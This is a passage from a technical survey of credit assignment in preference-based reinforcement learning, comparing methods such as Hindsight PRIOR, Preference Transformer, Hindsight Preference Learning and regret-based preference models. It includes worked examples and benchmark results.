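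The world model is a transformer that Robine and colleagues designed for video games. Verma and Metcalf adapted it to robot states and removed the part that predicts rewards, since the reward function is still changing while the world model trains. An encoder compresses each state into a short code. It trains during the initial exploration phase and stays fixed afterwards. The transformer learns to predict the next state's code from the preceding states and actions, and it continues to train every 2,000 steps. The world model trains only on data from the agent's replay buffer, so it needs no extra experience or labels.

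Each time the program refits the reward network, it runs every labelled segment of 50 steps through the world model, one step at a time. At the end of the segment, the transformer predicts the state that comes next. The program records how much attention each earlier state and action receives in this final prediction. It adds the weight of the state to that of the action and averages over the M layers of the network:

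$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \big(\text{attn}^{\,l}_{s_t} + \text{attn}^{\,l}_{a_t}\big)$$

The result α_t is the estimated importance of step t. Attention only indicates how much a step counts, not how good it was, so Verma and Metcalf do not use it as a reward. Instead they multiply it by the segment's predicted return Ĝ, the sum of the rewards that the network currently predicts. This product is the target for the step. An *auxiliary objective*, a loss added to the main one, penalises the squared distance between each predicted reward and its target:

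$$L_{prior} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\hat r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2, \qquad L = L_{CE} + \lambda L_{prior}$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons, and the constant λ sets the weight of the added term. Verma and Metcalf used λ = 1,000 on Meta-World and 5 on the DeepMind Control Suite. The rest of the training loop is the same as in PEBBLE. The reward network still computes a reward from a single state and action, and the policy never uses the world model. Verma and Metcalf report that, with simulated teachers, their method did better on average than PEBBLE and three of its extensions.

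Suppose the network predicts a reward of 0.5 for each step of the door segment "approach, grasp, pull, idle", so the return is 2, and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The targets are then 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2. The predictions differ from these by 0.3, 0.1, −0.7 and 0.3, so the loss, which is the mean squared error, is 0.17. Training on this loss shifts reward from the other steps to the pull, which the comparison alone could not do.

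The same weights show how the auxiliary loss can distinguish between the three rewards that explained the first door comparison equally well: the target reward, the rival that also rewards idling, and the grasp-only reward. The rejected segment (approach, miss, idle, idle) has a return of 0 under all three, so its targets are 0 for any attention weights.

| Reward | Loss on the preferred segment | Loss on the rejected segment | Sum |
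|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Rival | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Grasp only | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |

The auxiliary loss is lowest for the target, so the method can identify it without asking the teacher another question. This is the best case for the method. If the world model had instead given 0.6 of its attention to the grasp and 0.2 to the pull, the target and the grasp-only reward would swap places in the table. The comparison can't be used to tell which of the two is right, so the outcome depends entirely on the attention weights.

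### Consequences of the auxiliary loss

The formulas have several consequences that Verma and Metcalf do not discuss. These follow from the algebra alone, and the comparison loss may compensate for some of them in practice.

RUDDER's guarantee does not carry over to Hindsight PRIOR, because RUDDER divides a return fixed by the environment, while Hindsight PRIOR divides the reward network's own prediction, which may be wrong and changes with every update. The reward network also cannot always match its targets, because a step's weight depends on the whole segment but the network receives only a single state and action. If the same pull has a weight of 0.6 in one segment and 0.1 in another, and both segments have a predicted return of 2, its targets are 1.2 and 0.2. A network that fits both equally well predicts 0.7, so the rewards in a segment may not match the division given by its attention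 weights.

Attention weights are never negative, so all the targets in a segment have the same sign as its predicted return, and they cannot credit one step while blaming another. Suppose the arm grasps the handle, loses it, grasps it again and opens the door. Losing the handle changes what happens next, so that step may well have a large attention weight. If it does, and the predicted return is positive, the mistake gets a large positive target. RUDDER would give it a negative reward, because the predicted return falls when the arm loses the handle.

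The sign of the return is partly arbitrary. If the miss has a weight of 0.6 in the rejected segment, a predicted return of 2 gives it a target of 1.2, the highest in the segment, while a predicted return of −2 gives it a target of −1.2, the lowest. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the first case into the second without changing any predicted preference. Whether an important mistake gets credit or blame therefore depends on the general level of the rewards, which the comparisons don't determine. The method may still often get the sign right, because if the network's rewards start near zero, comparisons tend to push the returns of preferred segments above zero and those of rejected segments below it. But a decent segment that loses to an excellent one can keep a positive return, and its mistakes then get positive targets.

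The auxiliary loss also affects the level of the rewards. In the worked example, adding 1 to every reward raises the return from 2 to 6 and the targets to 0.6, 1.2, 3.6 and 0.6. The comparison loss does not change, but the auxiliary loss rises from 0.17 to 1.53. The method therefore tends to determine the constant that the labels leave open, for reasons unrelated to what the teacher wants. This can do harm in tasks that end at the goal. Adding a constant to the rewards did not change the 2022 loss.

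A reward of zero everywhere makes the auxiliary loss zero, because the return and all targets are then 0 and every prediction matches its target for any attention weights. Only the comparisons prevent this outcome, since a network that predicts zero everywhere has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 per pair. This is consistent with Verma and Metcalf's finding that the agent learned nothing when λ was very large.

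How strongly training moves the rewards towards zero depends on whether the program treats the targets as fixed during an update or lets the gradient pass through the predicted return used to compute them. Verma and Metcalf do not specify which. If each step in the worked example again has its own adjustable reward, gradient descent with fixed targets changes the rewards for the approach, the grasp, the pull and the idle step in the proportions −0.15, −0.05, +0.35 and −0.15. These add up to zero, so the return stays at 2 and the update only moves credit between steps. If the gradient passes through the return, the changes are −0.32, −0.22, +0.18 and −0.32, each 0.17 lower than before. The update moves the same amount of credit to the pull but also reduces the return of the preferred segment, which works against the comparison loss.

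The size of λ matters here too. For a segment with the same reward c at every step, the auxiliary loss is

$$L_{prior} = c^2 \Big(T \sum_t \alpha_t^2 - 1\Big)$$

The bracket is zero if attention is uniform and grows as attention concentrates on fewer steps. For a 50-step segment with a reward of 0.1 per step and attention spread evenly over 25 of the steps, the bracket is 1 and the loss is 0.01. With λ = 1,000, the term adds 10 to the total, while a comparison in which the network gives both segments an equal chance of being preferred adds 0.69. Verma and Metcalf describe λ as a constant that keeps the two losses on the same scale. On Meta-World, the losses can only be on the same scale if the rewards are close to zero, if they already follow the attention weights, or if attention is nearly uniform.

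The formula can also penalize a correct reward. A simulated cheetah running at a steady speed earns the same reward at every step, so any non-uniform attention pattern pulls the learned reward away from the correct one. λ is 200 times smaller on the Control Suite than on Meta-World, which limits this effect.

If attention is uniform, every target is the segment's average reward, and the auxiliary loss equals the variance of the rewards within the segment, which Ren and colleagues penalise. Hindsight PRIOR therefore differs from a general preference for even rewards only to the extent that its attention weights are uneven, and it improves on that preference only if the more important states get the larger weights.

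### Prediction as a measure of importance

Predicting the next state may not single out the right steps. In the robot experiments, Verma and Metcalf gave the world model the simulator's internal state, which describes the robot and the objects in detail. If this description is complete, the last state and action determine what comes next, and a perfect predictor can ignore everything before them. Once the door is open, its angle is part of the current state, and the model doesn't need the earlier pull to predict the next angle. This is another form of RUDDER's explaining-away problem. Arjona-Medina and colleagues changed the network's input to avoid it, while Hindsight PRIOR uses whole states as input.

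Verma and Metcalf examined whether the model attends to past states when the current state would suffice. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, they had the character jump from a platform to a rope and inspected the attention weights. The model attended to earlier states, including the moment of take-off. This is encouraging, but it is a single manoeuvre, which they chose because its critical moment is obvious. A game image may also leave out information that earlier images supply, such as the direction of a jump, so attention to the past helps prediction here in a way that it need not for a fully described robot arm.

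Later work on world models suggests that their attention is often unfocused. In *Learning to Focus*, De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025) argue that standard attention begins by treating all past steps as equally relevant, and that agents have too little data to learn quickly which ones matter. They added a bell-shaped weighting that favours steps at a certain distance in the past, which the network could adjust during training. On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience each, the average score rose from 13% to 23% of the human level. This is indirect evidence about Hindsight PRIOR, because they measured scores rather than how well attention matches importance, and their model also predicts rewards. Still, the result is a reason for concern about Hindsight PRIOR, which trains its world model on similarly limited experience. If attention stays close to uniform, the method reduces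 to favouring rewards spread evenly across steps. The focus that helped in the games was also based on distance in time, and a step can be useful for prediction because of when it happened, whether or not a viewer would care about it.

The weights also don't depend on what the teacher wants. Suppose one teacher judges clips by whether the door opens, and another by whether the arm brushes against a cup on the way. The world model produces the same weights for a given clip in both cases. The teachers' labels can change the return that the method divides among the steps, but not each step's share. If the arm barely moves the cup, the contact hardly affects the next state, so the event that matters most to the second teacher may get very little credit.

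*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) gives a language model a record of what the agent did and asks it which earlier events explain a particular outcome, a narrower task than predicting what comes next. The model assigns a weight to each event it names. A program then moves the reward for the outcome to those events in proportion to their weights, and can repeat the process for the causes of those events. The total undiscounted reward stays the same. The paper tests the method in Crafter, a survival game, with all of the reward given at the end of the episode. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, its agent earned about twice as much reward as one trained with another credit assignment method based on a language model, and a standard algorithm did little better than random play.

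Like Verma and Metcalf, Corcoll and colleagues keep the explanation separate from the reward, so changing what the agent should value does not change which events led to an outcome. However, they explain the outcomes that earn the reward, such as building a tool, while Hindsight PRIOR's weights refer to whichever state follows the segment's last step. Corcoll and colleagues also have a known reward to redistribute, which preference-based learning lacks. In preference-based learning, the event to explain would be the teacher's choice, and a world model trained only on replayed experience has no data about that choice.

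## Learning importance from the labels or from future outcomes

Two methods divide credit without using a world model's attention. Preference Transformer (2023) learns from the teacher's choices which steps mattered. Hindsight Preference Learning (2024) scores each step together with what happened next. Both change the preference model, the formula that turns rewards into a predicted choice, while Hindsight PRIOR keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and adds a second loss.

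### A weighted sum of history-dependent rewards

Kim and colleagues replaced the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1}{\exp \sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1 + \exp \sum_t w_t^0\, \hat r_t^0}$$

The reward r̂_t depends on every state and action from the start of the segment up to step t, so it is non-Markovian. The weight w_t depends on the whole segment, including the steps after t. If every weight is 1 and the reward depends only on the current state and action, the model reduces to the standard one.

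History matters when the current state leaves out something the teacher saw. Kim and colleagues wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do two backflips in a single jump, so the reward had to reflect how many times the robot had already flipped. With 300 human comparisons, an agent trained with Preference Transformer learned the double backflip, but an agent trained with a Markovian reward did not.

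A single network computes both the rewards and the weights. Its first part is a causal transformer, in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs. It summarises the segment up to each step. A final attention layer turns each summary into a query, a key and a value, as in ordinary attention, except that the value is a single number, which serves as the reward. For each step i, the layer outputs z_i, a weighted average of all the rewards in the segment. The segment's score is the average of these outputs:

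$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \text{softmax}\big(q_i \cdot k_1, \dots, q_i \cdot k_H\big)_t$$

H is the number of steps, q_i is the query of step i, and k_1 to k_H are the keys. The weight w_t is the average attention that step t receives, and the weights sum to one.

The only training signal is the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons, but the push on each reward now depends on the step's weight. For fixed weights, the push is (1 − P)w_t in the preferred segment. In the door example, if the approach, the grasp, the pull and the idle step have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and P is 0.5, the pull gets a push of 0.3 and the approach one of 0.05. Training also shifts weight, roughly towards steps with above-average rewards in the preferred segment and below-average rewards in the rejected one. A step that starts with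 slightly more weight therefore gains reward faster, which further increases its weight. This can concentrate credit on the steps that matter, but it can also reinforce an early mistake.

The labels still constrain only the score of a segment, so they can't separate a step's weight from its reward. If the pull is the only rewarded step, a weight of 0.5 with a reward of 4 gives the same score as a weight of 0.8 with a reward of 2.5. A history-dependent reward adds more ambiguity. If the reward is Markovian, comparing "approach, grasp, pull, idle" with "approach, grasp, idle, idle" isolates the pull because the shared steps cancel. Once the reward depends on history, the final idle steps may not cancel, since they follow different steps, and the network can credit the idling after the pull instead of the pull itself.

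Policy training uses the rewards but not the weights, which affect the policy only through the rewards they helped to shape. For each recorded step, the program feeds the most recent transitions (100 in the experiments) into the network and takes the reward of the last one. The policy's input is only the current state, although its reward may depend on earlier ones. Kim and colleagues tried adding the previous step's predicted reward to this input, but the results got worse. They suspect that the training algorithm's settings suited Markovian inputs.

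### Tests with human labels

Kim and colleagues tested the method offline, meaning the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Much of this data came from D4RL, a public collection. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and receives the task reward only near the goal. Other tasks involved running, hopping, or using a robot arm to lift a cube or move a can.

Kim and colleagues provided the labels themselves, making 100 to 1,000 comparisons of three-second clips per dataset. In AntMaze, they ranked a robot that had fallen over below one that was still walking, even if the fallen one was closer to the goal. The baselines were the standard per-step reward network and a recurrent network whose rewards depend on history but are weighted equally. They trained all policies with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from recorded data. The table gives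 averages over eight runs. Results for the arm are success rates in per cent, and results for the other tasks are scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

| Reward used for training | AntMaze | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 59 | 84 | 79 |
| Standard network | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Recurrent network | 24 | 71 | 69 |
| Preference Transformer | 49 | 84 | 75 |

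The AntMaze gap is large and appears in all four datasets, which cover two maze layouts. On one of the large-maze datasets, however, Preference Transformer scored only 20, compared with 44 with the task reward. The locomotion gap is less reliable because one Hopper dataset, recorded while a policy was still learning, accounts for 18 of the 21 points between Preference Transformer and the standard network. On that dataset, the standard network scored 11.6, with a standard deviation of 30 across runs.

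These results do not show that the attention weights caused the gains, because the recurrent baseline lacks the weights but is also a different kind of network. Results with a simulated teacher also raise doubt, since that teacher adds up the task reward with equal weights and leaves no uneven weighting to learn. Preference Transformer still scored 50 in AntMaze, against 26 for the standard network, while the two tied at 80 in locomotion. Kim and colleagues think that access to history gives the reward a more helpful shape. At least in AntMaze, much of the advantage is probably unrelated to how people weigh moments.

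Preference Transformer also plots weights and rewards for two AntMaze segments. The weight peaked when the robot turned towards the goal in the successful segment and when it flipped over in the failed one. The reward rose as the robot neared the goal and fell after the flip. So Preference Transformer can treat a mistake as both important and bad, which Hindsight PRIOR cannot do within a segment whose predicted return is positive. However, two segments are too few to show how often the weights peak at the right moments.

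### Rewards that depend on what happened next

People who watch a clip see how it ends, which affects how they judge the earlier steps. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lottery ticket. Buying one is a good decision if you know it will win, but rewarding ticket purchases in general would be a mistake. The method therefore learns a reward for each step given its future, and averages over likely futures.

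A variational autoencoder encodes the futures. This generative model compresses data into short codes and can turn codes back into data. The code z_t describes the k steps after step t, with k = 5 by default. The autoencoder trains on unlabelled recorded behaviour. Another part of it, the prior f, learns to predict from a state and action alone which codes are likely to follow.

During reward learning, the program encodes the future that actually occurred in the clip. The score of a segment is the plain sum of the conditional rewards, r̂(s_t, a_t, z_t), and the Bradley–Terry model and the cross-entropy loss work as before. To label the recorded data for policy training, the program draws N = 20 codes from the prior and averages:

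$$\hat r(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat r(s,a,z^{(n)}), \qquad z^{(n)} \sim f(\cdot \mid s,a)$$

Preference Transformer uses earlier steps to assign reward to each step, while Hindsight Preference Learning uses later ones. Only Hindsight Preference Learning removes this extra information before the policy trains, so the resulting reward depends only on the current state and action.

### The gambling example

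Suppose an agent can gamble or play safe. The gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while the safe action always leads to a neutral state. The data contain four comparisons. A successful gamble beats the safe action in two of them and a failed gamble in the third, and the safe action beats a failed gamble in the fourth. Three of the five gambles in these comparisons succeed, so the labelled data make gambling look much more likely to succeed than it is.

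Under the standard model, the first two comparisons raise the reward for gambling, the fourth lowers it, and the third has no effect because both clips contain the gamble. The net effect is to raise the reward for gambling and lower the reward for the safe action by the same amount. But the labels are consistent with a wide range of rewards. The table shows three possible rewards for gambling, with the other rewards fixed at 2 for the good state, −2 for the bad state, and 0 for the neutral state and the safe action.

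| Reward for gambling | Successful gamble | Failed gamble | Safe choice | Expected return of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 1.8 | 3.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

All three rewards rank every labelled pair correctly. An agent that maximises the second reward still plays safe because the bad outcomes outweigh the bonus for gambling, but one that maximises the third reward gambles.

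Gao, Fang and colleagues trained both methods 500 times from different random starting points. The standard model predicted every label correctly in every run, but in almost half of the runs it gave gambling a higher reward than the safe action. Accuracy on the labels therefore doesn't show whether a model has assigned credit correctly. A share so close to half suggests that the starting point matters more than the slight upward push from the data.

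Hindsight Preference Learning can give the gamble a reward of 1 when the good state follows and −1 when the bad one does. The unlabelled data contain both outcomes at their true rates, so the gamble's average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8, compared with 0 for the safe action. In the 500 runs, the method consistently ranked the safe action higher.

This result is not strictly a measure of reward recovery. The target rewards only the outcomes, so an exact copy of it would give both first actions the same reward. Hindsight Preference Learning assigns part of the outcome's reward to the action that made it likely, much as a Q-value does. If the outcome state also keeps its reward, the total reward includes the outcome twice. That is harmless in this example but could distort a choice between options closer in value.

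The averaging also has limits in larger tasks. The likely futures are those of the policies that produced the recordings, and a better policy might act differently in the same situation. A five-step future is also very short, about 0.15 seconds at the frame rate of the human-labelled locomotion clips. In Meta-World, lengthening the futures first improved the success rate and then made it worse or unstable, probably because the autoencoder could not represent long futures well.

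### Benchmark results and a lesson from re-runs

Gao, Fang and colleagues reused the human labels from the Preference Transformer project and reran the earlier methods in their own code. The locomotion results changed considerably.

| Method | Hopper replay data, 2023 | Same, re-run in 2024 | Average of four datasets, 2023 | Same, re-run in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 11.6 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 77.7 |
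| Preference Transformer | 84.5 | 77.4 | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| Hindsight Preference Learning | – | 83.0 | – | 90.0 |

In the re-run, Preference Transformer's advantage over the standard network shrank from 21 points to 3. The re-run used the same labels and the same kind of policy training but differed in implementation details. One difference was a final step that replaced negative locomotion rewards with zero. Without this step, performance dropped severely in some tasks. Gao, Fang and colleagues suspect that negative rewards encourage an agent to end the episode, which Hopper can do by falling over.

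Comparisons of equally long segments do not determine this constant. Preference Transformer does not determine it either, because its weights sum to one, so adding a constant to every reward shifts both scores equally. Kim and colleagues instead shifted and rescaled the learned rewards using the best and worst returns in the data. Much of the original Hopper gap may therefore reflect the general level of the rewards rather than how credit is divided. However, the gap did not vanish entirely. With AWAC, another algorithm for recorded data, the standard network scored 31.2 on the same Hopper data and Preference Transformer scored 68.7.

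Hindsight Preference Learning showed its clearest gain on a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. With human labels and recordings of human demonstrations, it scored 70.9, compared with 14.1 for the standard network and 11.2 for Preference Transformer. Imitating the preferred clips without learning a reward scored 36.4, so the rewards learned by the two older methods hurt performance here. In four Meta-World tasks with simulated labels and AWAC, the average success rate was 64% for Hindsight Preference Learning, 55% for the standard network and 35% for Preference Transformer, although the standard network did best of the three at pressing a button.

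Averaging over futures resembles averaging over several reward networks, which can itself improve a reward. But the standard method still performed worse than Hindsight Preference Learning when it used ensembles of 5 or 20 networks, so the gain does seem to come from the futures.

### What each method needs

| | Hindsight PRIOR | Preference Transformer | Hindsight Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
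| Source of credit | Attention when predicting the next state | Teacher's choices | Teacher's choices and observed futures |
| Data besides labels | The agent's own experience | None | A large set of unlabelled recordings |
| Extra network | World model | None; a transformer replaces the reward network | Autoencoder for futures |
| Input to the reward in policy training | Current state and action | Up to 100 recent steps | Current state and action |

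Only Preference Transformer learns the importance of each step from the labels alone. Its weights can therefore reflect the teacher's aims, unlike those of Hindsight PRIOR, but it has to learn more from the labels. Hindsight Preference Learning uses unlabelled data to estimate how often an action leads to each outcome, and needs the labels only to learn which outcomes are better.

### Later tests with few or conflicting labels

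*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Preference Transformer with the standard network on eight Meta-World tasks, using simulated teachers. With only 200 labels, Preference Transformer's average success rate was 39%, below the standard network's 42%, and it never succeeded at sweeping a block aside. In a plot of one segment, the standard network's rewards were almost flat, while Preference Transformer's varied more but still differed greatly from the target.

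Their own method takes the weights from one expert demonstration. A step gets more weight the closer it is to some step of the demonstration. The weights enter the Bradley–Terry formula as in Preference Transformer, but the reward for each step stays Markovian. The method succeeded in 69% of attempts with 200 labels. With 200 human labels, it also did better than Preference Transformer at closing a box (56% to 19%) and at sweeping an object into a hole (70% to 39%). The comparison favours it because the demonstration is extra information. The weighting also assumes that the steps that matter resemble expert behaviour, so a blunder gets little weight even when it decides the teacher's choice.

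Gao, Shi and colleagues then used the same demonstration weights in Hindsight PRIOR's auxiliary loss. With 200 labels, the success rate fell from 75% to 37% at sweeping, from 59% to 33% at pulling a handle and from 48% to 38% at turning a dial. Since both versions used weights from the same source, the drop comes from how the method uses them. Gao, Shi and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between the auxiliary loss and the preference loss. This favours placing weights inside the preference model. However, the comparison covers only three tasks and offline training, whereas Hindsight PRIOR was designed for an agent that gathers new experience.

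With very few labels, the choice of comparisons matters more than the network. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave each method ten comparisons labelled by a program. Preference Transformer averaged 31 points on ten Meta-World tasks, and OPRIDE averaged 65 with the same network architecture. The difference was smaller in AntMaze, where Preference Transformer scored 50 and OPRIDE scored 57. OPRIDE selects pairs for labelling where its estimates of long-term value disagree most, and it discounts the future more heavily where those estimates are uncertain.

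Yang and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of zero at every step. In one pushing task, such an agent scored 57.5, while Preference Transformer with ten labels scored 16.7. An offline algorithm avoids actions that its data do not cover, so it can reproduce good recordings even if the reward is uninformative. High offline scores are therefore weaker evidence of good credit assignment, which is why *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* mostly avoids D4RL, though it still uses the pen labels from the Preference Transformer project. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses that project's Hopper labels.

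History-dependent rewards do better with larger sets of human labels. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used labels from 100 crowdworkers for locomotion and AntMaze. It compared a per-step network with PrefMMT, a 2025 transformer that processes states and actions separately before combining them. In AntMaze, PrefMMT scored 49 and the per-step network 26, nearly the same gap as in 2023 with different labels. In locomotion, the scores were 77 and 61. The per-step network again did badly on the Hopper replay data, scoring 27.5, but PrefMMT still leads by 10 points on average without that dataset. The per-step network did slightly better at closing a window, a task that always follows the same sequence.

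People disagree about what matters, which a single set of weights ignores. PrefMoE addresses this with four reward modules, called experts, and a router that uses the segment to set how much each one contributes. It did no better than PrefMMT with labels from 10 people, but led by 7 points in locomotion with labels from 100. However, the router receives only the segment and not the identity of the person who judged it, so it cannot represent two people who disagree about the same pair.

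PrefMMT was also sensitive to wrong labels. When Yuan and colleagues flipped a further 30% of the labels, its locomotion score fell to 57, below the 60 scored by a per-step method that filters out suspicious labels. Access to the whole history can let a network fit more of the wrong labels.

### Editing a clip to find the decisive step

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) generates the comparisons that credit assignment needs. A language model processes the recorded numbers from each clip, a second model processes selected images, and the program combines their outputs into a label, so no person labels the clips. When one clip is clearly better, the language model identifies the steps that made it better and changes one of them slightly, for example by delaying the gripper. The program keeps the edited clip only if the language model rates it worse than the original.

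In the door example, this could turn a successful pull into a failed one and leave the other steps as they were. Such a pair isolates a single step, like the comparison in which the arm grasps the handle and does not pull. PRIMT adds an auxiliary loss for these pairs:

$$L_{cf} = \sum_t m_t \log\big(1 + e^{\hat r(s_t^{cf}) - \hat r(s_t^{*})}\big) + \sum_t (1-m_t)\big(\hat r(s_t^{*}) - \hat r(s_t^{cf})\big)^2$$

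Here s* is a state of the original clip, s^cf is its edited counterpart, and m_t is 1 at edited steps and 0 elsewhere. The first term raises the original clip's reward above the edited clip's at edited steps, and the second keeps the two rewards equal elsewhere.

With a Markovian reward and a single edited step, this loss adds little. Unedited steps cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the ordinary loss on the pair is identical to the first term. The second term is zero because identical states get identical rewards. The terms have separate effects only when the edit covers several steps or when the language model also smooths the neighbouring steps, as PRIMT allows. The information about credit therefore comes mainly from the edited clip, and the auxiliary loss mostly gives that clip more weight.

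The ablations support part of this account. Final performance dropped clearly on the door-opening and object-pickup tasks when Wang and colleagues removed the edited clips. It also dropped when they kept the clips and removed only the auxiliary loss, so the extra weight or the smoothed steps must matter in practice. In plots, the full method's learned rewards followed the target more closely than those of the versions without the edits or the loss.

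On two locomotion and six manipulation tasks, PRIMT did better than other methods that use labels from language or vision models. It roughly matched PEBBLE, which learned from a perfect simulated teacher, and surpassed it on two tasks. That comparison does not isolate the effect of credit assignment, because PRIMT also starts with useful clips that a language model generated. The tests include neither Hindsight PRIOR nor Preference Transformer.

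An edited clip can also be physically impossible. If the edit makes the pull fail but leaves the later steps unchanged, the door is open although nothing opened it. The language model also has to guess which step was decisive. In PRIMT, it helps make the judgment it then explains, but with a human teacher it would have to guess another person's reasons.

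## Whether people judge by summed reward or by regret

Weighting steps, encoding futures and editing clips all assume that a teacher's choice reflects the rewards collected within a segment. Knox and colleagues (2022) dispute this and propose that people compare segments by *regret*, meaning how far each one falls short of the best possible behaviour. If they are right, a network trained on people's choices learns roughly how much worse each step was than the best alternative, which is close to what credit assignment aims for.

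### How regret ranks segments

Write V*(s) for the return that the best possible policy would collect from state s, and Q*(s, a) for the return if the agent first takes action a and then follows that policy. The *optimal advantage* A*(s, a) is Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

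The probability of a choice follows the same logistic curve as before, with regret in place of the return:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^0) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big)$$

If each action has only one possible outcome, the values of the intermediate states cancel. A segment's regret is then V* at the start, minus the rewards collected, minus V* at the end. Regret therefore depends on where the segment starts and ends as well as on the rewards it collects.

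Suppose each step of a door-opening task gives a reward of −1, knocking a cup subtracts 1 more, and the episode ends when the door opens. The value is −1 when the arm is gripping the handle, because it needs one more step. The value is −2 when the arm is at the handle but not gripping it, −3 when it is one step away and −4 when it is two steps away. In one segment the arm approaches the handle but knocks the cup, and in the other it starts out gripping the handle and retreats.

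| Step | Reward | Value before | Value after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach: moves closer, knocks the cup | −2 | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| Approach: reaches the handle | −1 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Retreat: lets go | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Retreat: moves away | −1 | −2 | −3 | 2 |

The approach has a return of −3 and the retreat −2, so a teacher who sums rewards prefers the retreat with 73% probability. The approach has a regret of 1 and the retreat 4, so a teacher who judges by regret prefers the approach with 95% probability. Most people would presumably agree with the second teacher.

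Regret also doesn't depend on luck. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal odds, and the safe action earns 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better action. A noise-free teacher who judges by regret prefers the gamble even in a clip where it loses. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

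### What regret labels determine

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is *identifiable*. Suppose a teacher labels every pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely often, favours the segment with lower regret, and splits ties evenly. Any reward function that fits these labels perfectly then has the same optimal policies as the target reward.

The proof uses the fact that a segment's regret is never negative, and is zero exactly when all its actions are optimal. The segments the teacher ranks highest are therefore those with only optimal actions. Together, these segments contain every optimal action in every state, which is enough to determine the optimal policies. Two reward functions that produce the same ranking must therefore have the same optimal policies.

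The argument holds even without noise in the labels, whereas summed reward requires noise in some tasks. In the gamble, a noise-free teacher who sums rewards ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether the prize is 11 or 9. Yet the gamble is the best action only if the prize is 11. A teacher who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the ranking by regret whenever it changes the best policy.

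The theorem assumes that the learner can search all reward functions and compute regret exactly. It also assumes that the teacher recognises optimal behaviour, which is more doubtful. Even under these assumptions, it guarantees only that the learned reward function leads to the right policies. Potential shaping changes V* and Q* by the same amount, so it leaves regret unchanged. The learner therefore cannot tell from any number of regret labels whether the target reward function gives reward only for the pull or partly for the grasp.

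### The study of 2022

To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant learned to drive a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars: −1 for a step on ordinary road, −2 on brick, +1 for a coin, −1 for a roadblock, +50 for the delivery and −50 for hitting a sheep. Participants then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. Knox and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

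They then computed how well each model predicted the choices, using the known rewards and fitting only their scale. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore gave the choices people made a probability of about 57% (as a geometric average), compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Regret fitted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

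A second test supports the idea more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the drive that improved the van's position more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs large enough to test. So people took into account where a drive started and ended.

The regret model also learned better rewards from these labels. With 18 to 91 comparisons, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which produced policies worse than random driving when trained without that part.

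All of this evidence comes from one grid task in which participants knew the reward function, so it shows how people apply a reward function they have been taught. Because every action had a deterministic outcome, the task cannot show whether people judge a decision by its quality or by how it happened to turn out.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Both models add up one number per step and pass the difference between two segments' sums through a logistic function. If people judge by regret, the standard network trained with the standard loss therefore learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the program then uses as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences of this mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

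In the door example, a network trained on regret labels would ideally score the four steps −1, 0, −2 and −2. Each score measures what that action contributed. An agent does not need to look ahead, because the best action in every state is the one with the highest score.

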